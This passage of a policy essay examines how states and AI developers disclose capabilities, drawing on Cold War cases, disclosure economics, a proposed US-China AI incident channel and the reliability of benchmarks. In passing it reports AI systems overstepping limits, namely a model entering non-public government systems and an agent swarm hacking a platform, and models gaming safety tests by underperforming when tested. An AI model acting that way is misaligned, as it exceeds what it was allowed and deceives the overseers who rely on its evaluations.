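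American officials concluded that China was moving faster than they had thought. In 2009 Gates had said that China would have no comparable aircraft by 2020, but shortly before the flight he acknowledged that the Chinese might be further along than American intelligence had predicted. American officials were less sure what China meant by the timing. When Gates asked President Hu Jintao about the flight, Hu and other civilian leaders seemed not to have known about it. Hu then said that it had nothing to do with the visit. The timing may have reflected poor coordination in Beijing rather than a message to Washington.

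Outside analysts used the aircraft's shape in the photographs to estimate how visible it would be to radar from different directions. The photographs revealed much less about its electronics and engines. China showed more in 2018, when it displayed the J-20's missiles at the Zhuhai air show.

The flight did not obviously change American plans. Gates had already decided to end production of the F-22, the most advanced American fighter, and the government did not reverse that decision. The J-20 entered service in 2017, although Gates had expected China to have no such aircraft by 2020. If China hoped to impress Washington, it succeeded to some extent, but there is little sign that it gained a concession or provoked a damaging response.

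### What the cases cannot show

These four cases are famous because something interesting happened, so they leave out secrets that governments kept and reveals that rivals ignored. Including displays that alarmed the other side into racing faster, such as Soviet bomber flyovers and Sputnik, would make reveals look riskier. Because states also hide or exaggerate their strength, a study in The Republic of Agora (2024) describes the historical record as uneven and prone to sampling bias.

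It is also hard to know what the rivals thought. Russian archives are only partly open, and Chinese records on the J-20 are closed. Much of the evidence about Soviet beliefs comes from American intelligence estimates or from memoirs written after the Soviet Union collapsed. Mahnken relies on open sources, does not judge whether they are true, and calls for detailed case studies of selective disclosure.

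Even with complete archives, it would be hard to isolate the effect of any one reveal, because the Soviet Union was responding at the same time to American budgets, speeches and spies, and to its own economic troubles. The cases are good evidence about what leaked and when, but weaker evidence that a particular reveal deterred anyone.

### Which lessons carry over to software

The most useful lesson for AI is to show what a system can do without showing how it does it. The Pentagon did this with stealth, and Holmes recommends it generally. For example, he suggests convincing a rival that a missile can hit ships from several hundred miles away while keeping the technical data secret. A state can similarly demonstrate an AI model while keeping it on its own servers. It has to be stricter about access, though, because a rival can use the model's answers to train its own, whereas a photograph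 of an aircraft isn't enough to build one.

Mahnken's idea of getting some last value from an ageing capability should work even better for AI, because developers replace their models so often. A state could demonstrate a model it is about to retire. This is safe only if the rival couldn't use the older model to catch up, so the state should still keep the weights secret.

The missing sentence in Smyth's book is a stronger warning now than it was in 1945, because anyone can save a technical report the day it appears and compare it with a later version in seconds. A developer that quietly deletes a paragraph shows its rivals which paragraph to study, so it needs to finish its security review before it publishes.

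Rigging a test is also riskier with software. Soviet engineers could not repeat the Homing Overlay test, but a rival can often test an AI product as soon as it goes on sale. If the product does much worse than it did in the demonstration, the rival will have reason to doubt the next demonstration too.

Stealth was safe to reveal mainly because it was hard to copy, and that protection mostly disappears with software. The Soviet Union had the theory in 1962 and still had no stealth fighter in service when it collapsed in 1991. Chinese AI models have recently trailed American ones by months. Stealing software is also much more damaging. Lockheed took about eight years to deliver 59 F-117s, and the wreck in Serbia gave Russia only pieces to study. A rival that stole a model's weights could run 59 copies as soon as it had enough chips. For software, the danger that Allison and Herzog raised deserves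 more weight than either of Green and Long's variables.

It is also hard to make a rival waste money on AI. Soviet spending on air-defence radars did little for the rest of the economy, but a country that responds to an AI demonstration by buying chips and training engineers can use both for almost anything. The Cold War cases are a better guide to revealing computing capacity, which a rival would still need years to match.

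## Choosing how much to say: categories and thresholds

When Harold Brown announced stealth technology in 1980, he said that it altered the military balance but gave no figures. AI developers have a similar choice. If a model scores 83 on a test of cyber skills, its developer can publish the score, give a range, say only that the score is above 60 (a threshold disclosure), or say nothing. Vaguer statements usually reveal less, but a rival will ask why the developer was vague and may work out the answer.

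### How silence comes to mean weakness

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman, in a study of warranties, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods end up revealing it, even when the goods are mediocre. The argument also applies to states. Suppose a rival thinks a state's capability is equally likely to rate 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The state knows its rating, can prove it without losing anything, can't fake a better one, and wants the rival to rate it as highly as possible.

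1. If no state offered proof, the rival would assume the average, 3. A state rated 4 or 5 does better by proving it.
2. The rival now knows that silent states rate 3 or less, and assumes 2. So a state rated 3 offers proof too.
3. The states that are still silent rate 1 or 2, and the rival assumes 1.5. A state rated 2 therefore offers proof.
4. Only a state rated 1 stays silent, and the rival knows what its silence means.

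This process is called unraveling, and it also works on vague claims. If a state says only that it rates at least 3, the rival will assume it rates exactly 3, because a state that rated 4 would have said "at least 4". A sender that picks its threshold after seeing its own score therefore hides very little. The process runs the other way for a state that wants to look restrained. If it won't open its data centres, the rival assumes it has the most to hide.

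Real states keep many secrets, and their rivals don't always take secrecy as a sign of weakness. So at least one of these assumptions must often be false.

### When a state can keep quiet

Proving a capability usually has a downside. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) added a cost of disclosure, such as the help it gives competitors, and found that only firms with good enough news then disclose. Suppose offering proof lowers a state's payoff by 1.2 points on the five-point scale. A state rated 5 still offers proof, because it nets 3.8, more than the 3 it would get for silence. The rival then rates silent states at 2.5, so a state rated 4 also offers proof and nets 2.8. A state rated 3 stays silent, because proof would net it only 1.8 and silence now earns it a 2. The rival therefore can't distinguish between states rated 1, 2 and 3.

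A very strong state may have more to lose from a demonstration than others do, because its methods are the ones most worth copying. Suppose a 5 loses 2.5 points by offering proof, and any other state loses only 0.2. In one stable outcome, the 3s and 4s offer proof, and the 1s, 2s and 5s stay silent. The rival rates silent states at about 2.7, so a 5 does better by staying silent than by proving itself, which would net it only 2.5. Silence could then mean that a state is weak or that it is the strongest of all. I think this describes secret weapons better than full unraveling does.

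A sender may also have nothing to show. Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that investors often can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news. If there is an even chance that a state has never tested its capability, the rival rates a silent state at about 2.6. States that know they rate 3 or more offer proof. Those that know they rate 1 or 2 can stay silent, because the rival can't tell them from untested states.

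AI developers often don't know everything their models can do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) gives the example of GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better when prompted to reason step by step. A government may know even less about models that companies in its territory keep in-house. If it requires those companies to test for dangerous capabilities, it can no longer plausibly claim ignorance, and rivals can infer more from its silence.

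Finally, unraveling requires a suspicious audience. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment. One player saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a second player or leave the message blank, but could not lie. The second player then guessed the number, in steps of one half, and earned up to 110 points for accuracy. The first player earned more for a higher guess, from −29 points for a guess of 1 to 110 for a guess of 5. They played 45 rounds, with new partners and randomly assigned roles.

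Senders showed high numbers but hid many of the low ones, and receivers who saw a blank guessed too high. With full unraveling, senders would have hidden only 1s, and receivers would have guessed 1 after every blank. Senders predicted the receivers' guesses accurately on average, so they were hiding low numbers because it earned them more points. A sender with a 2 earned 17 points if the receiver saw it and guessed correctly, but 38 if the receiver saw a blank and guessed 2.5. Receivers became more suspicious when the researchers told them the number after each round.

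An intelligence service is probably more suspicious than the people in this experiment, but it gets much less feedback and may not find out for decades that it misjudged a silent rival.

### How a vague report can persuade

A sender may do better by fixing the form of its report before it knows the result. *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, gives the example of a prosecutor who chooses what kind of investigation to run but must report whatever it finds. Only 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. With the right investigation, the prosecutor can get convictions in 60% of cases, even though the judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

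The same numbers fit a dispute between states. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a state's new capability is decisive and a 70% chance that it is weak. The rival will back down if it thinks the chance of a decisive capability is at least 50%. If the state says nothing, the rival stands firm. If the state commits to full disclosure, the rival backs down only when the capability is decisive, which is 30% of the time.

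Now suppose the state commits to a coarser report. If the capability is decisive, the report always says "above the line". If it is weak, the report says "above the line" in three cases out of seven and "below the line" in the other four. The rival knows this rule. It hears "above the line" with probability

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

and when it does, the chance that the capability is decisive is 0.3/0.6, or 50%. That is just enough to make it back down. The state therefore gets its way 60% of the time, twice as often as with full disclosure.

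The state can do this without lying or tossing a coin. Because capabilities vary by degree, it can set a threshold that some weaker systems also pass. If the rival thinks that 60% of the systems the state might have would pass, and that half of those would be decisive, then a truthful "it passed" has the same effect.

Aiming for exactly 50% is risky, though. If the rival in fact needs to be 55% sure, or if it started out at 25% rather than 30%, it will stand firm regardless of the report. The state would then do worse than with full disclosure.

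### A rival that might attack first

Suppose the rival also has a second threshold. If it becomes more than 90% sure that the capability is decisive, it attacks before the state can use it. Full disclosure then never makes the rival back down, because the rival stands firm if the capability is weak and attacks if it is decisive. A vague report can make the rival back down by keeping its belief between the two thresholds.

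| Share of weak cases reported as "above" | How often the rival hears "above" | Its belief that the capability is decisive | What it does on hearing "above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | Attacks |
| 1/7 | 40% | 75% | Backs down |
| 2/7 | 50% | 60% | Backs down |
| 3/7 | 60% | 50% | Backs down, but only just |
| 4/7 | 70% | 43% | Stands firm |

A state that isn't sure where the rival's lines are should choose something like 2/7. The state would give up some successes but gain a margin of error on both sides.

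The vague report protects the state that sends it, but the rival would do better with full disclosure. Suppose the rival loses 4 by backing down. If it stands firm, it loses nothing against a weak capability and 8 against a decisive one. If it attacks, it loses 3 against a decisive capability and 13 against a weak one, where the war was needless. These losses produce the two lines, at 50% and 90%. The rival's average loss is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 under full disclosure and 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 under the vague report in the 3/7 row. The rival always prefers full disclosure when it alone has a decision to make, because it can ignore information it doesn't want.

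But a state that expects an attack may strike first. If full disclosure leads a state with a decisive capability to do so, and the rival loses 12 when it does, then the rival's average loss from full disclosure is 0.3 × 12 = 3.6. Now both sides prefer the vague report. Baliga and Sjöström's big power can prefer ignorance for a similar reason, because what it can find out changes what the small power does. Rivals therefore have some reason to negotiate how much each will say, even if each would like to know everything about the other.

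### Who could make the commitment believable

This works only if the state keeps to its rule once it knows the result. A state with a weak capability would always want the report to read "above the line". If nothing prevents this, the rival will hear "above the line" whatever the truth is, so it will learn nothing, stay at 30% and stand firm.

The persuasion model assumes this commitment, as Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) note in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. They study an adviser whose public advice reaches both an attacker and a defender. In one of their games, revealing a well-chosen part of the truth helps the defender as much as possible without helping the attacker, which revealing the whole truth can't do. But both players in the game trust the adviser, and rival states would first have to find one they both trust.

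An outside body could run the test and publish the result, whatever it was. Both states would have to see this rule beforehand, and the state under test must not be able to cancel publication after seeing a bad score. A domestic law requiring companies to publish every result against fixed thresholds would stop a government from releasing only the flattering ones. A foreign rival might still suspect secret exceptions, especially for military models.

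A state can also build a record. Under the 3/7 rule, an honest state would report "below the line" 40% of the time. If a state reported on ten unrelated capabilities and all ten were "above", the rival would have good reason to doubt the reports, because an honest state would produce that record only 0.6% of the time. So a state has to announce some disappointing results, even though doing so hurts it, before the rival has much reason to believe its good ones.

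The arrangement works only if states with decisive capabilities also want to stay vague, because they fear that full proof would cause a leak or provoke an attack. Without that fear, some of them would offer full proof. A larger share of the remaining "above the line" reports would then come from weak states, the rival's confidence that such a report came from a state with decisive capabilities would fall below 50%, and it would stop backing down.

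### Thresholds in AI companies

AI companies already sort models by risk. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two levels for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. Companies use such levels to decide what safeguards a model needs, but foreign governments can read them too.

Some of these labels are vague in the way that works best in the persuasion model, although the companies chose them out of caution. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology for a similar reason. A rival that sees such a label should conclude only that the model may have the capability.

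The levels are weak commitments, though, because each company sets its own thresholds and can change them. OpenAI's 2025 revision, for example, dropped persuasion from the categories it tracks. The levels also keep little secret, because companies usually publish them alongside long reports with scores on many tests.

Shevlane and colleagues, who included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, suggested a more secretive use of thresholds. They worried about what developers would do with each other's test results. A company that learned of a competitor's results before release might rush out its own product. Results on dangerous capabilities also tend to track general ability, so a company might learn from them that it was falling behind and cut back on safety to catch up.

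They sketched an example policy for reports between developers. A developer would promptly tell others about unexpected or important problems with a model's aims or behaviour, normally with only a high-level overview of how it trained the model. It would report dangerous capabilities only when they passed certain thresholds, which could be high enough to avoid sharing fine detail, and would say more once it deployed the model. Internally, it would still want tests with numerical scores and a wide range of difficulty, so that it could notice dangerous capabilities developing before they reached the thresholds.

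A high threshold hides progress below it but reveals a lot when a model crosses it. If only decisive systems can pass, reporting a pass amounts to full disclosure in the case where disclosure is most likely to provoke an attack. A high threshold also gives others little time to prepare. This may be acceptable between competing companies, but a state whose rival might strike first would be safer with a lower threshold that less dangerous systems also cross.

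### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China are trying to agree on a related threshold for incidents. Sedensky (2026) reports in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that on September 20, 2026, after talks with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said Washington had proposed a notification mechanism for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

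Within a week, both governments announced that they had agreed to set up an incident channel and a regular dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical. The main difference is that the White House writes "SI" ("super intelligence"), the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

The channel is mainly useful for preventing a mistake. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation. They thought either government might then have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked.

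Neither announcement said what counts as an incident. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements also did not say who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one government could still misread a technical event as an attack.

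The November talks do not appear to have settled this. Bessent had said beforehand that the dialogue in Shenzhen would cover testing methods as well as the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on November 19. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology. The next day, Bessent stressed an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. His remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) include no threshold for alerts. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has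 explained how the military agreement will work. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December.

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show how different thresholds would cover different events. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone had accessed individual patients' records. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). If similar things had happened to Chinese systems, a threshold of serious damage would probably have excluded the health service intrusion. A threshold of unauthorised entry into a government system would have included that intrusion but not the hack of a private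 platform. A test of whether Beijing could mistake the event for an attack might have included both.

I think the last of these is the best starting point, because it matches the channel's purpose and doesn't require either side to measure a capability. It also gives less away. An alert that 700 agents had broken into a company on their own would reveal what American agents can do. A government could instead say which systems were affected, whether the activity was continuing, and that the government hadn't ordered it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has similarly said that cooperation might start with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details, according to EconoTimes.

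Each side also needs someone who will answer when the other calls. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. According to Lim and Kok, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said it would help for the two sides to designate contacts and agree on incident categories and emergency procedures. He thinks they can do this without trusting each other, as long as both accept that they share some vulnerabilities.

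The plan leaves out private companies, although their models are the most likely source of an incident and a government can't report what companies haven't told it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes a partial remedy for the United States, in which a government coordinator would collect reports of dangerous capabilities from companies and researchers and pass the important ones to agencies that could act on them. Without something like this, Dye's problem affects the channel too, because if Washington stays silent after a strange event, Beijing can't tell whether it is hiding something or doesn't know.

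Regular contact would help with this. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to make a habit of talking before they need to. A monthly message, even one with nothing to report, would show that the line works and make an unexpected silence easier to notice.

### What repeated reports give away

One threshold report reveals little, but a series can show how fast a state is improving. Suppose a state promises to announce when its best model passes 40, 60 and 80 on a test, and makes the announcements in January, July and October. The rival learns that the second 20-point gain took half as long as the first, which may worry it more than any single score. In each month without an announcement, the rival also learns that the model is still below the next threshold. If the rival can run the same test on its own models, it can work out how far behind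 it is.

Reporting on fixed dates partly hides when a model crossed each threshold. If a model crossed three in a year, reports every June and December would still show that it crossed one in the first half and two in the second. An annual report would show only that it had crossed all three. The delay is acceptable for capabilities but not for incidents, so a state needs separate reporting rules for the two.

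The rival should never get to choose the thresholds as it goes. If it can ask whether a score is above 50, then above 75, then above 62, each answer roughly halves the remaining range. Seven answers are enough to find any whole-number score from 1 to 100.

A randomized report also becomes less vague each time the state repeats it. In the example, a decisive capability always produces "above the line", while a weak one does three times in seven. If the state makes a fresh draw for each report on the same capability, the rival's belief rises to 50% after one "above", 70% after two and 84% after three. A fourth raises it to 93%, and the rival attacks. A fixed line on a test avoids this because the same system gets the same result every time, so the rival learns nothing new from repeats.

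## What benchmarks and outside tests can prove

A claim that a model scored "above 60" can't be more convincing than the test behind it. Most published scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A rival can run the benchmark itself if the model is for sale, but otherwise the developer's score may be the only evidence the rival has.

A score shows roughly where a model ranks. Without the questions and the model's answers, it gives a rival little help in building a similar model, so it is one of the least risky things to disclose. But a developer can easily make a score misleading.

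China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (October 2026) reported that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals, the smallest gap on record. How much that gap matters depends on the tests. A model that scores 60% is nearly equal to one that scores 63%, but a model that scores 96% makes four times as many mistakes as one that scores 99%.

### How public scores mislead

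Public test questions often end up in training data, which inflates scores, but mistakes in the answer key can help expose this. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge. For 16 of them, the official answer was wrong or made no physical sense. A model that solved all 99 correctly would therefore score about 84%, and one that scored 95% would probably have been trained on the answer key.

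Developers also choose which scores to display. If two equally good models each win ten of 20 tests, either developer can truthfully publish only the ten it won. DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash in September 2026 with benchmark results above those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Early third-party evidence pointed to good performance for the price but no clear lead in intelligence (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*).

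A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. It can still prove that a model has reached a certain level, but not that the model is ahead of its rivals. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which introduced Humanity's Last Exam, notes that models already scored above 90% on popular older tests. Ordinary people used to beat every model on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions, but its website has crossed out that claim. When Anthropic and OpenAI released new models in the same week of February 2026, their headline scores differed only slightly. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert argues that these differences did not settle which model to use.

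Few public benchmarks measure anything an army would do. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judged in 2026 that Chinese models could support intelligence analysis and operational planning. It relied partly on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation, reports that leading Chinese models scored about 50 to 56%, 5 to 10 points behind the American models. Skill at software engineering is some evidence of general reasoning, but it doesn't show how a model handles false reports planted by an enemy.

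Cyber tests are closer to military use, but each covers only part of an attack. In June 2026, *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Mythos in some bug-finding tests. Less than four weeks later, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, found Kimi K3 far behind the best American models, although it did better than GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder. Both findings can be right, because the benchmark the institutes used gives a model a flaw and measures whether it can build a complete exploit, which is a different skill from finding the flaw.

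### Best performance and reliable performance

Most benchmarks measure whether a model can do something, but a military user also needs to know how often it will fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, tests this with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. A model's ceiling is the share of families in which it answers at least one variant correctly, and its floor is the share in which it answers all four correctly.

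The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and all five had a ceiling of 100%. Their floors averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between ceiling and floor ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. One model had a ceiling of at least 98.5% but a floor of 18.6%.

For the best models, much of this gap arises because the chance of a mistake grows with each added question. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are random, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Over 32 steps, the length of the simulated network attack in the Kimi K3 test, the figure falls to 38%. The exam also exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the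 wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text. A high score in mathematics is therefore poor evidence that a model can reliably read an aerial photograph.

How a model will be used determines whether a rival should worry about its best result or about what it can do reliably. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 finished the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, on a deliberately vulnerable network that the testers had already given it access to. A defender should take that rate seriously because an attacker can often try again, but a commander who needs the attack to work on a particular night couldn't rely on it.

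### Why high scores prove more than low ones

A high score is hard to fake if the questions are new and the answers are hard to guess. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes rules for writing such questions in mathematics. Each question must have a single definite answer that a reader has no realistic chance of guessing, even with several tries, and at most three of five current models may solve it. A guesser with a 1% chance on each question would have about a one in 1,000 chance of getting at least three of 20 right. The remaining way to cheat is to have human experts or a different model answer the questions, so the rival also needs to know who or what produced the answers.

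A low score proves much less, because a developer can hold back a model's abilities. In October 2026, Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). A poor result on a cyber test would show what that model can do as released, but not what Moonshot could build. Models may also underperform without their developer's direction, because they increasingly recognise when they are being tested, according to Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026).

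Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer has a strong capability. A strong developer publishes a high score 60% of the time and otherwise holds back or tests badly. A weak one gets a high score 2% of the time, by luck or cheating. A high score then raises the rival's estimate from 50% to 97%, but a low score only lowers it to 29%. If strong developers become more secretive and publish high scores only 20% of the time, a low score lowers the estimate from 50% to 45%, so the rival learns almost nothing from it.

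### Reasons to look weaker

Companies usually want their models to look capable, but regulation has given them a reason to understate dangerous capabilities. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes the American system since Mythos as licensing in all but name. After the June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, an American company could reasonably fear that a record hacking score would delay its next product.

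Chinese companies face similar pressure from both governments. Reuters reported in July that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, so a company that wants customers abroad may prefer not to look too advanced. The Center for a New American Security wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of each major release, which would give companies another reason to avoid an alarming score.

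A government may also want its companies to look weak. In one of ChinaTalk's fictional scenarios, Beijing keeps a model as capable as Mythos for its own agencies and has the developer release a weakened version. Four of the newsletter's contributors put the chance of something like this at 10, 15, 20 and 45%. One of them argues that such a model would be easier to hide than a mine or a factory, because nobody outside China has a confident estimate of its computing power.

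This is evidence of a motive, but neither Axios nor ChinaTalk identifies a company that secretly lowered a score. Moonshot announced its reduction. Companies also still boast. For example, Z.ai's co-founder Jie Tang has said that China will have a model as good as Mythos before the end of 2026. Developers will most likely keep advertising high scores in programming and mathematics while playing down their results in hacking and biology. A rival should therefore be most careful about trusting low scores in the fields that worry it most.

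### Who runs the test

The developer has the best access. It can test a model months before release, with the safeguards off and as many attempts as it likes, and it can search its own training data for the test questions. It also learns about failures it never has to publish, so a rival will discount its good news but should give more weight to results that embarrass it. In one small example, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest floor on Google's own exam, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

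Private firms such as Artificial Analysis mostly test models that customers can already use. They measure quality, speed and price, but usually learn nothing about unreleased models or what a model can do without its filters. A rival has some reason to believe their results, because their business depends on a reputation for accuracy and the rival can repeat many of the tests. Axios reported that in June Artificial Analysis, an American company, ranked the Chinese model GLM-5.2 alongside GPT-5.5 at about a fifth of the running cost.

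A private tester hired by the developer may get better access, but it has a reason to please its client. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, to test a later version of V4 Pro. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed and ran the tests, that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and that the two had agreed the fee in advance. Other developers should copy these sensible terms, but even under them the tester still hopes to be hired again and the developer still chooses who tests it.

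Government testers can see their own country's models early. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* (2026). CAISI can normally test only the public version of a foreign model. A rival will assume that whatever a government tester learns also reaches that government's spies, so a Chinese company would be unwise to lend CAISI an unreleased model.

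The rival also knows that the tester's government has a stake in the result. CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, in 2025, found it behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption, and warned of risks to American national security (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). A British partner helps a little, although Beijing would hardly consider Britain neutral. The joint test of Kimi K3 compared it with unnamed American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Withholding the names kept some American capabilities vague but also prevented outsiders from repeating the comparison.

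### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of only about two months. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved in seven of CAISI's nine tests.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 |
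| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research science | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |

DeepSeek had not reported results for the first three tests, and on those it trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points. On the other four it trailed by 3 to 7. Saturation explains part of the difference, because scores can't be far apart on a test where every model gets above 90%. It doesn't explain why DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics but lost to it by 16 points on PortBench, whose questions have never been public. Tuning for public tests would explain that, but so would being better at mathematics than at long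 programming tasks.

CAISI combined the results using a method from school testing. The method gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. On the resulting scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

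Several features of CAISI's evaluation should reassure a sceptic. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported a finding unfavourable to the American industry, that DeepSeek was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

There are still good objections. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields, and two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning, each rested on a single test on which DeepSeek did badly. Different weights could have produced a shorter lag. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives some independent support for a lag of more than two months, at least in hacking. It found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed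 about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. But Barry works for Epoch AI, which is also American.

The objection that would matter most in Beijing is that only CAISI can run PortBench. A Chinese institute could build its own secret test and get the opposite result, which would be equally hard to check. CAISI plans to publish a detailed description of PortBench, but that won't let DeepSeek verify its score. Publishing the questions would, but then every developer could train on them. A cryptographic proof of the result, if one is possible, could let DeepSeek verify the score without the questions being published.

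## Demonstrations whose results anyone can check

CAISI's secret test convinces only people who trust CAISI. A sender can avoid this difficulty by solving a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check, and publishing only the answer. A rival can then confirm the answer without trusting the sender.

Italian mathematicians used such demonstrations in the sixteenth century. Around 1515 Scipione del Ferro, a professor in Bologna, found a way to solve cubic equations such as x³ + 6x = 20. Anyone can check that 2 is a solution, because 8 + 12 = 20, but nobody else had a general way to find such answers. Scholars defended their posts in public problem-solving contests, so del Ferro kept the method secret, but he passed it on to his student Antonio Maria Fior.

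In 1535 Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia, a mathematics teacher in Venice, and each set the other 30 problems. All of Fior's were cubics of this type. Tartaglia had heard that Fior had a secret method, so he looked for one himself and found it days before the deadline. He then solved all 30 problems in about two hours, by his own account. His answers proved that he had a method without showing what it was. But just knowing that a method exists can help a rival find it, as it had helped Tartaglia. In 1539 Tartaglia told Girolamo Cardano his method in return for a promise of silence, and Cardano published it six years later.

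### Factoring: RSA-260 and RSA-896

The security of RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number, which means finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give it. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such numbers as a challenge. In early September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number online and wrote that it divides RSA-260, a 260-digit number on the list. A single division confirms this, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 270-digit RSA-896 with help from Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors.

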